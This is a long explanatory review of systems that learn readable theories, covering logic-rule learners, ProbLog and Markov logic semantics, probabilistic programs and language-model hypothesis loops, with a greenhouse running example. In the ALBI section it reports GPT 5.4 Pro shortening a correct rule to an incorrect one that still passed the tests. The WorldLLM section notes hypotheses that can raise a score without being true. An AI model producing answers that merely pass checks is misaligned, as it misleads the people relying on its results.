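Newer learners can handle much larger problems, but the rules they find aren't always readable. *Learning Big Logical Rules by Joining Small Rules* (Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues, 2024) describes a learner that finds rules with more than 100 conditions. A person could check any one condition but would struggle to keep the whole rule in mind.

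Other researchers use neural networks to find the rules. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) describes a network that is trained in advance on rule learning and can then propose rules for new data in a few milliseconds. With 512 properties, it took less than 12 milliseconds. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of properties, so ten times as many properties would need about a hundred times the memory.

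*GLIDR* (2025) describes a neural learner for large collections of linked facts. It could fit a collection of 123,182 entities into the memory of a single graphics card, but would be too slow to be practical at that size. In a medical collection, it learned that X is a result of Y if X is a result of some Z₁, Z₁ occurs together with some Z₂, and both Z₁ and Z₂ are results of Y. Most of this rule is the familiar idea that a result of a result is a result. Although every word of the rule is plain English, it is hard to say what Z₂ adds.

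### Language models as rule writers

A language model can also replace Popper's generator. Benterki, Vain and colleagues (2026), in *ALBI*, give a model the background knowledge and the examples and ask for three hypotheses at a time. Prolog tests them, and the model gets a report on which examples they got wrong and tries again, for up to 20 rounds. On 30 tasks from Popper's own benchmark, the results were:

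| Generator | Tasks solved | Average rounds | Average time | Average rounds with meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popper's solver | 30 | 6.8 | 82 seconds | Names make no difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30 | 1.7 | 334 seconds | 2.6 |
| GPT 5.4 Pro | 30 | 1.4 | 1,632 seconds | 1.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30 | 1.5 | 398 seconds | 2.5 |

The last column comes from a test in which Benterki and colleagues replaced names such as "parent" with codes such as "p1". The models still solved every task, so they weren't relying only on the names. But the benchmark is public, so they may have recognized some problems by their structure. The tasks also contained no noise.

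One task had no negative examples, so Prolog could confirm that a rule fit the examples but could not catch one that was too general. Gemini wrote the textbook solution anyway, presumably relying more on prior knowledge of the subject than on the examples. When asked to simplify its answer, GPT 5.4 Pro cut a correct rule down to an incorrect one that still passed the tests.

Replacing the solver with a language model also gives up a guarantee. If Popper finishes its search without finding a rule, the grower knows that no exact rule exists within the limits set, which is a good reason to suspect a mislabeled tray or a missing predicate. If a language model fails for 20 rounds, an exact rule may still exist within those limits.

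### Who supplies the predicates

In most of this work, a person has already chosen the predicates, and choosing them well can be most of the problem. In *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested an older learner, Aleph, on nine kinds of poker hand. They disguised the hands as trains, with suits as shapes and ranks as loads, so that language models couldn't just recall the rules of poker. Aleph learned six of the nine when the background knowledge gave each card a fixed position, but none when it listed the cards in no particular order. A rule for recognizing a pair has to require two different cards of the same rank, and with the unordered list Aleph had no way to state that the cards were different. Without that requirement, the rule would find a pair in every hand, because any card matches itself.

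The researchers then had language models invent the missing predicates, with names and definitions, for Aleph to use. This succeeded in 58 percent of attempts. Letting the models criticize their own predicates raised the figure to 73 percent, and running the predicates on examples in Prolog and showing the models the results raised it to 80 percent. The models also built on earlier inventions. For example, the rule for a straight flush combined a predicate for cards of the same suit with one for consecutive ranks. Access to earlier predicates raised success on the straight flush from 63 to 94 percent but slightly lowered it on the simpler flush, possibly because the old predicates were a distraction.

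*Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP* (2025) has language models design the predicates from text descriptions of the data. Yu and colleagues object that this captures only what the descriptions mention, and may miss a useful predicate that nobody thought to mention. Their own evidence comes entirely from poker, where people already have a word for every concept the models needed to find, so it doesn't test the harder task of inventing a predicate for something that has no name yet.

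### Exact but unreadable

Suppose a learner explains wilting with an invented predicate:

```
wilts(T) :- salted(T), inv1(T)
inv1(T) :- clay_pot(T), unshaded(T)
inv1(T) :- near_door(T)
```

Anyone with the grower's notes can determine whether `inv1` is true of a tray. But a list of the cases where a predicate is true doesn't explain what those cases have in common. A grower might conclude that clay pots out of the shade and trays near a drafty door both dry out quickly, and rename the predicate `dries_quickly`. The theory is then much easier to read, but the name is a new claim that the learner never tested. If trays near the door wilt from cold instead, the name is wrong even though the rules still fit the data.

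A wrong name can also mislead someone about which cases a rule covers. Yu and colleagues present this rule as a success:

`one_pair(Hand) :- has_duplicate_rank(Hand)`

The rule reads well, but it also counts a full house as "one pair", because a full house has duplicate ranks. The negative examples for each hand were all lower-ranked hands, so nothing in the data distinguished exactly one pair from at least one. A poker player would notice the error at once, but in an unfamiliar field a reader would have only the name to judge the rule by.

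Gentili and colleagues tested whether language models can name predicates that a learner has invented. Several models, including GPT-4o, correctly named every missing predicate in a set of family relationships. In another test, the learner Popper invented a predicate that was true of two places if there was a road or a one-way street from the first to the second. GPT-5 suggested `direct_connection`, and two other models suggested `is_connected`. The researchers accepted both, but a reader could take `is_connected` to mean that one can also drive back, which a one-way street doesn't allow.

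They also removed most of the names from a set of chemical definitions, leaving 24 predicates to name. The models suggested plausible names, but the researchers couldn't tell whether the names were good and concluded that an expert would have to decide. Newer models would probably suggest better names, but someone would still have to compare each name with its definition. That gets harder when one invented predicate is defined in terms of others, since a reader may have to work through several definitions before reaching a familiar word. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) acknowledges that learned programs become less readable as they grow and include more invented predicates.

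Some invented predicates have no written definition. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) discusses a robot-planning system in which each invented predicate is itself a neural network, and its designers say the physical meaning of these predicates is hard to interpret. The system's rules look like any other logical rules, but as with the Neural Theorizer's symbols, a reader has to work out what each predicate means from what the network does.

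## Adding probabilities to rules and programs

Exact logical rules allow no exceptions. MYCIN's certainty factors did allow them, but lacked a consistent meaning. Since the 1990s, researchers have built languages that define exactly what the number attached to a rule means. A reader still has to know which language a theory is written in, because 0.9 means different things in different languages.

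### What 0.9 means in ProbLog

ProbLog adds probabilities to Prolog. A grower could use it to write:

```
0.9::wilts(T) :- salted(T), unshaded(T).
0.1::wilts(T) :- tray(T).
```

The first line gives salt a 0.9 chance of wilting an unshaded tray. The second gives every tray a 0.1 chance of wilting from some other cause, such as disease. If tray 3 is salted and unshaded, ProbLog calculates its chance of wilting as 0.91.

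The extra hundredth comes from the distribution semantics, which the computer scientist Taisuke Sato published in 1995. De Raedt and Kimmig (2013), in *Probabilistic Programming Concepts*, explain that lines like these are shorthand for ordinary rules plus probabilistic facts. Each probabilistic fact is true with a stated probability, independently of the others. Tray 3 has two: "salt takes effect on this tray" (0.9) and "another cause strikes this tray" (0.1). Each combination of true and false facts is a possible world, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of those truth values. Nothing is uncertain within a world, so ordinary logic determines which trays wilt. The probability of a query is the total probability of the worlds where it is true.

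| Salt takes effect | Another cause strikes | Probability of this world | Tray 3 wilts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | Yes |
| No | Yes | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | Yes |
| No | No | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | No |

The probabilities of the three worlds in which the tray wilts add up to 0.91. MYCIN's formula for combining two rules gives the same result, 0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.9). The formula is correct in ProbLog because the numbers are defined as the probabilities that independent causes take effect. De Raedt and Kimmig use the example of Russian roulette with two guns, each of which kills with probability 1/6. The program doesn't include the probability that pulling both triggers is fatal, but it follows from the rules as 1 − (5/6)², or about 0.31.

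The earlier calculation with twelve trays used 0.9 for salted, unshaded trays and 0.1 for the rest. To reproduce that in ProbLog, the grower has to restrict the second rule to the other trays or lower the first rule's probability to 8/9. A reader who didn't know the semantics would take 8/9 to mean that eight in nine of the salted, unshaded trays wilt, but the program predicts nine in ten.

Leaving out a rule can also make an outcome impossible under the program. Fierens, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2013) explain in *Inference and Learning in Probabilistic Logic Programs using Weighted Boolean Formulas* that the rules for a predicate together form its complete definition. If the grower deletes the second line, the program gives an unsalted tray no chance of wilting. One unsalted tray in the data did wilt, so the shorter program assigns the whole record a likelihood of zero, however well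 it fits the other eleven trays.

Including a variable in a probabilistic fact can affect a program's predictions as much as the fact's probability does. Suppose the grower writes out the fact about salt in full, as `0.9::salt_works(T) :- tray(T)`. Salt then has an independent 0.9 chance of working on each tray, and four salted, unshaded trays all wilt with probability 0.91⁴, or 0.69. If the grower writes `0.9::salt_works` instead, one event determines whether salt works on every tray, and all four wilt with probability 0.90. Either way, each tray has a 0.91 chance of wilting, so looking at one tray at a time won't reveal the difference.

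Rules can also contain "not", within limits. "A tray wilts if it isn't upright" and "a tray is upright if it isn't wilting" each make sense alone, but together they don't determine whether the tray wilts. Fierens and colleagues exclude programs that leave such questions undecided, and *Integrating Belief Domains into Probabilistic Logic Programs* (2025) keeps a similar restriction.

### Weights in Markov logic

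The numbers in Markov logic aren't probabilities. Richardson and Domingos, in *Markov Logic Networks* (2006), start from ordinary first-order logic, in which a world that violates any formula is impossible. They make such a world less probable instead. Each formula has a weight w, and the probability of a world is

P(world) = exp(w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + …) / Z

where n₁ is the number of cases in which the first formula holds in that world, and so on, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all worlds add up to one.

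Suppose there is one tray and one formula, "if a tray is salted, it wilts", with a weight of 2.2 (the natural logarithm of 9). The tray may or may not be salted and may or may not wilt, so there are four possible worlds. The formula is violated only in the world where the tray is salted but does not wilt, and each of the other three worlds is nine times as probable as that one. A salted tray therefore wilts with probability 0.9. But the formula is true with probability 27/28, or 0.96, because it also holds whenever the tray is unsalted. Adding the formula also lowers the probability that the tray is salted from 0.5 to 10/28, or 0.36, even though nobody has learned anything about how often growers salt their trays.

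An unsalted tray still has an even chance of wilting. To lower that to 0.1, the grower can add the formula "trays wilt" with a weight of −2.2. But this also lowers the chance for salted trays from 0.9 to 0.5, so the grower has to raise the weight on the salt formula to 4.4 to restore it. In the ProbLog program, by contrast, adding another cause can only make wilting more likely.

Richardson and Domingos acknowledge that when formulas overlap, as they usually do, their weights don't correspond one-to-one to their probabilities. They suggest specifying how often each formula should hold and letting software find weights that fit. A designer could show readers these frequencies, which are easier to interpret than weights, but readers still couldn't tell from them how much each formula contributes to a particular answer.

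The probabilities also depend on the number of objects, as *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) notes. Suppose the only formula is "if a tray wilts, the greenhouse is too hot", with a weight of 2.2. Before any observations of the trays or the temperature, the probability that the greenhouse is too hot is 0.64 with one tray and over 0.999 with twelve.

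In return, Markov logic can handle contradictions. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to write formulas describing their university department, such as "each student has at most one advisor". The combined 96 formulas were inconsistent, which would have made them useless in classical logic. Markov logic treats each formula as only a tendency, so the set can still produce useful probabilities. But Fierens and colleagues point out that Markov logic can't express some recursive definitions that ProbLog can, such as "two points are connected if a chain of links of any length joins them".

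### Can a reader retrace the answer?

Two facts for each of twelve trays make 24 facts and about 17 million possible worlds. Each extra fact doubles the number of worlds, so ProbLog looks for proofs of the query instead of listing every world. Tray 3 has two possible proofs of wilting, one through salt (0.9) and one through another cause (0.1). Adding these probabilities would give 1.0, which is wrong because it double-counts the worlds where both proofs hold.

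Correcting for such overlaps makes exact inference hard. The general problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical formula, and no known method is fast in every case. Inference in Markov logic is at least as hard. Fierens and colleagues' software converts a ProbLog program into one large logical formula and counts its solutions, weighted by probability. This method is exact and often practical, but the formula is hard to read. If the original rules are circular, the conversion also adds auxiliary statements. A reader can check the rules but must either trust the counting software or compare its results with those of a second program.

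A reader who wants a reason for an answer could ask for the most probable proof. *On the Implementation of the Probabilistic Logic Programming Language ProbLog* (2010) distinguishes the probability of a proof from the probability of the query. For tray 3 the two are close, at 0.9 and 0.91. If a tray instead faces 50 independent hazards, each with a 0.02 chance of wilting it, the tray wilts with probability 0.64, but the most probable proof has a probability of only 0.02. That proof would give the grower a correct reason but explain very little of the 0.64.

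When exact inference is too slow, software can approximate. One method calculates lower and upper limits on a probability. De Raedt and Kimmig use an example in which a burglary (0.1) or an earthquake (0.2) sets off an alarm, and Mary calls if she hears it (0.7). Counting only the proof through the earthquake gives a lower limit of 0.14 for the probability of a call. Assuming that the unfinished proof through the burglary will succeed gives an upper limit of 0.226, and the exact answer is 0.196. If the software stops early, a reader can see which proofs it has completed and how much the rest could change the answer.

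Sampling is more common in other probabilistic languages. The software generates random worlds and reports the fraction in which the query is true. With 1,000 worlds, the answer for tray 3 would usually fall between 0.89 and 0.93, but no chain of reasoning leads to the exact figure. Running the software again with the same random numbers reproduces the figure but doesn't explain it. Sampling also tends to miss rare events. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening has a 90 percent chance of occurring in none of the 1,000 worlds, in which case the software reports a probability of zero.

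### Programs that simulate

A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that makes random choices. In a simplified notation, a theory of a tray could be:

```
salty  = flip(0.3)
shaded = flip(0.5)
if salty and not shaded:
    wilts = flip(0.9)
else:
    wilts = flip(0.1)
```

Each `flip` is true with the probability in brackets. Each run of the program simulates a tray, and about 220 of every 1,000 trays wilt. The grower can also use the same program to infer a cause from its effect. If the grower's tray has wilted, the software can discard the runs in which the tray stayed upright. About 150 of the remaining 220 runs have salty compost, so the probability of salt is 0.68. The grower didn't have to write a separate rule for diagnosing salt. Only one of the two wilting probabilities applies to each tray, so this program gives exactly 0.9 for a salty, unshaded tray.

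Church, an early language of this kind based on Lisp, lets the programmer choose whether a repeated reference to a random choice reuses the first result or makes a new draw. A program can therefore use one salt effect for all the trays or a separate one for each. Stan is popular with statisticians for models with continuous quantities, such as the amount of salt. Pyro programs can include neural networks, but those parts are unreadable. Gen lets users write their own inference procedures.

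Discarding runs that don't match the data soon becomes impractical as the data grow. Even under H1, a simulation of the grower's twelve trays would reproduce the record only about once in 32 runs. With ten times as many trays in the same proportions, a match would take about 10¹⁵ runs on average. Many systems therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which starts from one possible set of values, makes random changes, and accepts or rejects each change in a way that favors values that fit the data. If the sampling stops too early, it may have explored only one of several good explanations. A person can't detect this by reading the program, because the program describes only the theory.

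### Language models that write the programs

Writing a probabilistic program takes expertise. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) proposed having language models do it. The language model translates English into program statements, and separate inference software computes the answer. "Salty compost is common" becomes part of the probabilistic model, "tray 13 wilted" becomes a condition, and "was its compost salty?" becomes a query. A person can compare each statement with the English, and the answer follows from the statements even if the language model would have given a different one on its own. The paper offered only small illustrations and described its proposal as a direction for future work.

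Model synthesis architectures develop this idea by writing a new program for each question. A language model first proposes which facts and variables are relevant, then writes a program containing only those. This keeps the programs short, but anything the language model leaves out has no effect on the answer, and the reader has to notice the omission.

### Learning the rules of a game

Other systems learn programs from experience, usually in video games, where researchers can compare a program's predictions with what happens next. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, have a language model study short stretches of play and write hundreds of small Python programs. Each covers one regularity, such as that a player who touches a skull dies. The system treats the output of each program as a prediction with some noise around it, so that no outcome is impossible. It then fits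 a weight θ to each program, deletes those with low weights, and repeats the process as new data arrive. To predict what happens next, it multiplies the programs' probabilities, using the weights as exponents, and rescales the result:

P(next) ∝ P₁(next)^θ₁ × P₂(next)^θ₂ × …

As in Markov logic, a weight is not the probability that a program is right. If one program gives a yes-or-no event a probability of 0.9 and no other program covers it, the combined prediction is 0.75 if the program's weight is 0.5 and 0.99 if its weight is 2.

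Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested the system on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. For each game, the system got a demonstration of less than a minute and up to 3,000 steps of play. They also tested it on altered versions of the games without a new demonstration. They compared it with a language model that chose moves directly, WorldCoder (which has a language model write a single program for the whole game), and PPO, a standard trial-and-error learner.

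| Method | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing moves | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with a planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

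The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, so PoE-World still lost by about 12 points. In Montezuma's Revenge, a positive score means the player collected a key. Only PoE-World did so, but its planning succeeded in just five of nine tries on the original game and four of nine on the altered one. Software had to identify the objects on the screen first, since the programs can't work from pixels.

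A person can read each of PoE-World's small programs, but its full model of Montezuma's Revenge runs to more than 4,000 lines. WorldCoder's model has fewer than 100 lines and is much easier to read, but it lets the player fly and includes bullets that don't exist in the game. To check one PoE-World prediction, a person would need to find every program that affects it and each program's weight. The experiments measured prediction and play but didn't test whether people could find errors this way.

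### Learning from advice

The system in Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, learns from both play and written advice. Each theory is a complete set of rules for a game, covering what each type of object does, what happens when objects collide, and how to win or lose. The rules are in a special language for video games, so every theory is also a playable game. The system keeps 20 candidate theories and weights them by

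P(T | E, L) ∝ P(E | T) × P(L | T) × P(T)

where T is a theory, E is the experience of playing, and L is the advice. To estimate P(E | T), the system replays its moves under each theory in 20 simulations and counts how often the observed events occur. For P(L | T), it gives a language model the theory and calculates how likely the model would be to write exactly that advice. "Avoid yellow" is more likely under a theory in which yellow objects are deadly. The system then copies the better theories, tries changing one rule at a time, and plans its next moves using the best theory.

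Colas and colleagues tested the system on ten games and compared it with 120 people. Advice written by earlier players reduced the median number of attempts from 4 to 2.25 for people and from 2.5 to 1.25 for the system. Without advice, a neural network learning by trial and error solved no levels in ten lives, and a language model playing directly never solved more than one level of a game.

The advice was sometimes wrong. In one game, both a person and the system were told that harmless green blocks were dangerous, and both avoided them for the first three rounds. Other players touched the blocks about five times in those rounds. The formula assumes the adviser believes the true rules, so it doesn't allow for mistaken advice. The Scientist AI design would allow for it by storing the advice as a communication act. Colas and colleagues also see a need for ways to judge how reliable advice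 is.

A person can read all 20 theories and even play them. The weight each theory gets from advice is less transparent, because it depends on the probability a neural network assigns to an exact string of words.

### Exploring an unfamiliar world

Courtis, Li and Sanner (2026), in *OPINE-World*, describe a system that has to work out even which objects a game contains. They tested it on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The system repeats four steps:

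1. It identifies objects in the latest image and matches them to earlier ones.
2. It updates notes in English about possible rules and goals, and a table of how often each action has had each effect on each type of object.
3. A language model writes or repairs a Python program that predicts the next state and whether the player will be rewarded. The system checks the program against every recorded move and returns any mismatches to the language model.
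4. The system uses the program to plan a route to the goal, or runs an experiment if it needs to know more.

The table helps the system choose experiments. To calculate an action's priority in a given situation, the system divides the count of the action's most common effect by one more than the number of trials, then subtracts the result from 1. An action with the same effect in nine out of nine trials has a priority of 0.1, while an untested action has a priority of 1. An action that splits evenly between two effects over ten trials has a priority of about 0.55. Since the games involve no chance, mixed effects mean that the system is overlooking some difference between the situations.

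The benchmark scores systems on how efficiently they complete levels, compared with people. GPT-5.5 scored 0.5 percent by itself. With OPINE-World, it scored 84.3 percent and completed 21 of the 25 games. The best of four other systems built on the same model scored 63.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5 percent by itself and 78.4 percent with OPINE-World, but only 58.2 percent when Courtis and colleagues removed the table of effects. In the nine games where removing the table changed how far the system got, the full version discovered 920 effects, compared with 449 without the table. Both versions correctly modeled nearly all the effects they discovered, so the version without the table mostly failed because it didn't try the right things.

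The notes, the table and the program are all readable. The notes also record the evidence for each idea, explanations the system has abandoned, and open questions, so a person can follow how a theory developed. But the program makes the predictions, and a language model is supposed to keep the notes consistent with it. If the two disagree, the notes may mislead a reader about what the system will do next.

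Courtis and colleagues caution that a program can match every recorded move and still be wrong about objects the system has never encountered. The Python program also contains no probabilities, so it suits games without chance but not greenhouses. If one in ten salted, unshaded trays stayed upright at random, the system would treat each one as an error in its program and look for a hidden difference that doesn't exist.

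## Having language models propose and revise hypotheses

Language models can also state hypotheses in plain English. Researchers usually have them do this in a loop much like the one Benterki and colleagues used for logical rules. The model proposes several hypotheses, software tests them on the examples, and the model revises the best one after seeing which examples it got wrong.

Given the grower's twelve trays, a model might first propose "salted trays wilt". That gets three trays wrong: the two salted trays that stayed upright in the shade and the unsalted tray that wilted. After seeing these, the model might add a condition about shade, which gives H1. H1 still gets the unsalted tray wrong, and the model could fix that by adding "and so does tray 9". Whether it does depends largely on how the designer set up the loop.

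### Candidates and rounds

Two papers from 2023 tested the loop with GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (Qiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used four kinds of puzzle: working out which objects set off a machine, translating made-up commands, transforming lists of numbers, and transforming small colored grids. In each round GPT-4 proposed one or five rules, and the software kept whichever fit the most examples. The loop stopped when a rule fit every example or the rounds ran out. The table gives the percentage of puzzles in which the final rule also got every new case right.

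| Rules per round | Maximum rounds | Machine | Commands | Lists | Grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct answers) | – | 28 | 0 | 40 | 14 |
| 1 | 1 | 45 | 46 | 42 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 48 | 70 | 52 | 9 |
| 1 | 3 | 47 | 95 | 53 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 59 | 85 | 61 | 15 |

Proposing more rules per round and running more rounds generally helped, though on the grid tasks even the best setting did only slightly better than asking the model for answers directly. On the command task, with three rounds, proposing five rules per round did worse than proposing one. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the rule that best fit the given examples sometimes fit only those examples.

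In *Hypothesis Search*, Wang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) sampled far more candidates. They used 100 puzzles from ARC, a collection in which each puzzle transforms colored grids by a hidden rule. For each puzzle, GPT-4 wrote 64 hypotheses, condensed them to eight, and wrote eight programs for each. Software ran the programs on the puzzle's examples and returned the errors to GPT-4 for up to three rounds of revision. The method solved 30 puzzles, compared with 17 when GPT-4 answered directly and 23 when it wrote 64 programs without first stating hypotheses. It solved 24 without feedback and 28 after one round.

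People who read GPT-4's 64 hypotheses for each puzzle found a correct one for only 49 of the 100 puzzles. If each hypothesis had an independent one in ten chance of being right, almost every puzzle would have had a correct one. On the other puzzles GPT-4 was probably repeating the same few mistakes, so more varied hypotheses would have helped more than a larger number of them.

### Proposing a rule and applying it

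In Qiu and colleagues' main experiments, GPT-4 translated the rules into code where necessary, and ordinary software applied them. When GPT-4 applied its own rules, it did consistently worse. On the commands, the share of puzzles it solved fell from more than 80 percent to almost zero. Wang and colleagues found a similar gap on the 100 ARC puzzles. Given hypotheses written by people, GPT-4 solved 45 puzzles when it wrote programs from them, but only 19 when it answered directly.

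Current models follow rules much more reliably than GPT-4 did, but a model that states a rule correctly may still reach its next answer some other way. Running the rule as code avoids this problem, provided the code correctly translates the English.

### Keeping one hypothesis or many

A loop that keeps only its best rule can't represent uncertainty between two good ones. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), an earlier paper by PoE-World's lead author and colleagues, describes a system that keeps a pool of English rules. After each new observation, a language model rewrites the rules that fit worst and keeps the best ones unchanged. The system then weights every rule by its prior and by how well it explains the observations so far, drops rules with low weights and copies those with high ones. The prior is inversely proportional to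 the number of words, so a six-word rule starts with half the weight of a three-word rule.

The system also uses the pool of hypotheses to choose experiments. Suppose the grower can't decide between H1 ("salted, unshaded trays wilt") and H3 ("salted trays wilt"). Both predict that a salted, unshaded tray will wilt, so growing another one won't help the grower decide. Growing a salted tray in the shade will, because only H3 predicts that it will wilt. The system makes the same choice by calculating which experiment has the largest expected effect on the hypotheses' weights.

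The researchers tested it on a version of Zendo, a game in which the player builds scenes out of colored blocks and learns whether each one obeys a hidden rule. After seven such experiments, the player judges eight new scenes. The system got 6.55 right on average. A loop that processed all the evidence together and then refined its rules got 6.18, people got 5.26, and a language model playing directly got 4.60. Guessing would get 4. When the system allowed for exceptions to its rules, its score fell to 5.35, and its pattern of mistakes became much more like people's. Zendo's rules have no exceptions, so assuming this gives a player an advantage that it wouldn't give a grower. The language model was good at proposing rules, but the experiments it proposed weren't consistently better than random ones.

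*Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, a successor by Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026), represents each hypothesis as an English sentence paired with a Python program. The sentence determines the prior and the program determines the likelihood. The researchers wanted to model how people learn, and people plausibly consider only a few hypotheses at a time. On 250 puzzles about lists of numbers, the system matched people's accuracy better with five proposals than an earlier program did by searching through 500,000.

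Because the system keeps so few hypotheses, its conclusions depend on the order of the data. Under Bayes' rule, the order of independent observations doesn't affect the posterior. But people who see 30, 31 and 33, followed by 24, 21, 36 and 39, tend to settle on "numbers around 30" and stay there. If the 31 comes near the end, they tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore the 31. The system reproduces these effects, and shrinking its pool from 70 hypotheses to 20 reproduced the stronger effect seen in people who were distracted by another task. This is a success for a model of human thinking, but it would be a defect in a scientific instrument, because two copies of the same system could produce different theories from the same records if they received them in different orders.

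### WorldLLM

The systems above test a hypothesis by running it as code. Levy, Colas and colleagues (2025), in *WorldLLM*, instead give the hypotheses to a language model and measure whether its predictions improve. Their system has three parts:

- The Statistician, a language model, reads the current hypotheses, the state of a text game and the player's action, and gives a probability for what happens next.
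- The Scientist, also a language model, reads recent events and the current hypotheses and proposes a revised set.
- The Experimenter plays the game to collect new events.

The game takes place in a room with water, seeds and young animals. Under the game's unstated rules, water turns a seed into a grown plant, a small herbivore needs one grown plant to grow up, and a big herbivore needs two.

In each of 400 rounds, the Experimenter supplies 150 events and the Scientist proposes several revisions, one after another. The score of a set of hypotheses H is the logarithm of its likelihood:

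score(H) = sum over events of log P(what happened | state, action, H)

The system decides whether to adopt a revision with the Metropolis rule, a standard step in Markov chain Monte Carlo. It always accepts a set with a higher score. It accepts a set with a lower score with probability

exp(score of new set − score of current set)

If the events are half as probable under the new set, the system adopts it half the time. Accepting a worse set is meant to let the search escape from a theory that is better than its neighbors but not the best available. But with 150 events, a revision that makes each one just 5 percent less probable has a 0.95¹⁵⁰ chance of acceptance, or about 1 in 2,200, so in practice the search rarely accepts a worse set. Levy and colleagues report that the search can get stuck, and suggest keeping several sets of hypotheses at once.

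The prior is uniform, so every set of hypotheses starts out equally probable. The acceptance rule therefore has no prior term, and the prior doesn't penalize a long list of particular cases relative to one general law. The Metropolis rule also assumes that the Scientist is as likely to move from theory A to theory B as from B to A. A language model doesn't guarantee this, so even after a very long run the accepted theories may not appear in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

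Levy and colleagues compared several Experimenters. One moved at random, and another followed a handwritten curriculum from easy events to hard ones. The best of the trained Experimenters received larger rewards for events to which the Statistician had assigned lower probabilities, which led it to look for events that the current theory failed to predict. The table shows how often the true outcome was among the Statistician's three most probable predictions, averaged over eight runs.

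| Source of events | Picking up an object | Growing a plant | Growing a small herbivore | Growing a big herbivore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hypotheses | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves | 48% | 18% | 0% | 4% |
| Reward for surprising events | 67% | 74% | 2% | 29% |
| Handwritten curriculum | 88% | 85% | 60% | 54% |

The hypotheses clearly helped the Statistician predict growth, which it could never do without them, but they made it worse at predicting what happens when the player picks something up. The results varied a lot between runs, and the test included only six events with small herbivores and three with big ones.

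Levy and colleagues also trained the Statistician's network directly on the same events, without hypotheses, and it got every type of event right. They had expected English theories to carry over better to a changed game, so they reworded the game's descriptions but kept its rules. With hypotheses, the Statistician's accuracy fell to zero on all three kinds of growth. The network trained directly on events also did badly, but still got 7, 21 and 67 percent.

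This failure occurred partly because many of the Scientist's sentences quoted particular events from the game, and the quotations no longer matched the new wording. Both language models were copies of Phi-3-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might have written more general rules. Levy and colleagues also propose a prior that favors short hypotheses.

They state that they want theories that improve the Statistician's predictions, whether or not those theories are correct. A sentence might raise the score because it primes a small model with the game's wording, or because of some other quirk of the scoring network. A person could easily understand such a sentence without learning anything true about plants.

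### Measuring discovery

*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced HypoGeniC, which uses a language model to generate hypotheses from labeled examples, such as pairs of tweets marked to show which one people shared more. It keeps a bank of hypotheses and scores each one by its accuracy so far, plus a bonus for hypotheses it has tested less. When the leading hypotheses get an example wrong, HypoGeniC adds the example to a second bank. Once that bank is large enough, the language model writes new hypotheses to explain the failures. *HypoEval* (2025) uses the same design to judge the quality of texts.

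HypoBench is a set of 194 datasets for comparing such methods. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HypoBench*, measure two things. The first is whether a language model that reads the hypotheses can classify new cases correctly. The second is possible only for artificial data, where the researchers chose the true rule themselves:

discovery rate = share of true features found × average correctness of their stated effects

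If wilting depends on salt and shade, and a method finds only salt but describes its effect perfectly, its discovery rate is 0.5.

On real tasks, such as spotting fake hotel reviews, four language models given no examples averaged between 60 and 67 percent. With HypoGeniC's hypotheses they averaged between 70 and 78 percent, and adding findings from published research raised the lower scores to about 75. These scores are for data from different sources than the examples used to generate the hypotheses. A small network trained directly on those examples did about as well on this data, scoring 77 percent. On data from the same source as the examples, it scored 85 percent, nearly nine points more than the best set of hypotheses. Some of this gap may come from patterns that nobody has put into words, and some from patterns specific to that source.

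On the artificial tasks, the best model recovered 94 percent of the true hypothesis when a single feature determined the outcome, but the best result fell to 39 percent when the rule combined features four levels deep. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better. Still, high accuracy on real data doesn't show that a method has found most of the patterns in the data.

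### Theories from published papers

*Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale* (Jansen, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes Theorizer, a system built at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that starts from scientific papers instead of raw data. A user asks for theories on a subject, and the system finds up to 100 relevant papers. An inexpensive language model extracts the relevant results from each paper. A second model turns these into theories, which it then criticizes and revises. Each theory contains one or more laws, each with a scope (the conditions under which it should hold) and the evidence for it.

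Jansen and colleagues had a language model write 2,856 theories about AI and language processing. They asked for either accurate theories or novel ones, and for comparison had the model write some from memory, without papers. To test the laws in these theories, they had a language model derive about five predictions from each law, search for papers published after the theories' cutoff date, and judge whether those papers supported the predictions. The tests involved 4,554 papers.

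| Request | Source | Laws that later papers tested | Support when tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate theories | Memory | 45% | 88% |
| Accurate theories | Papers | 51% | 90% |
| Novel theories | Memory | 4% | 34% |
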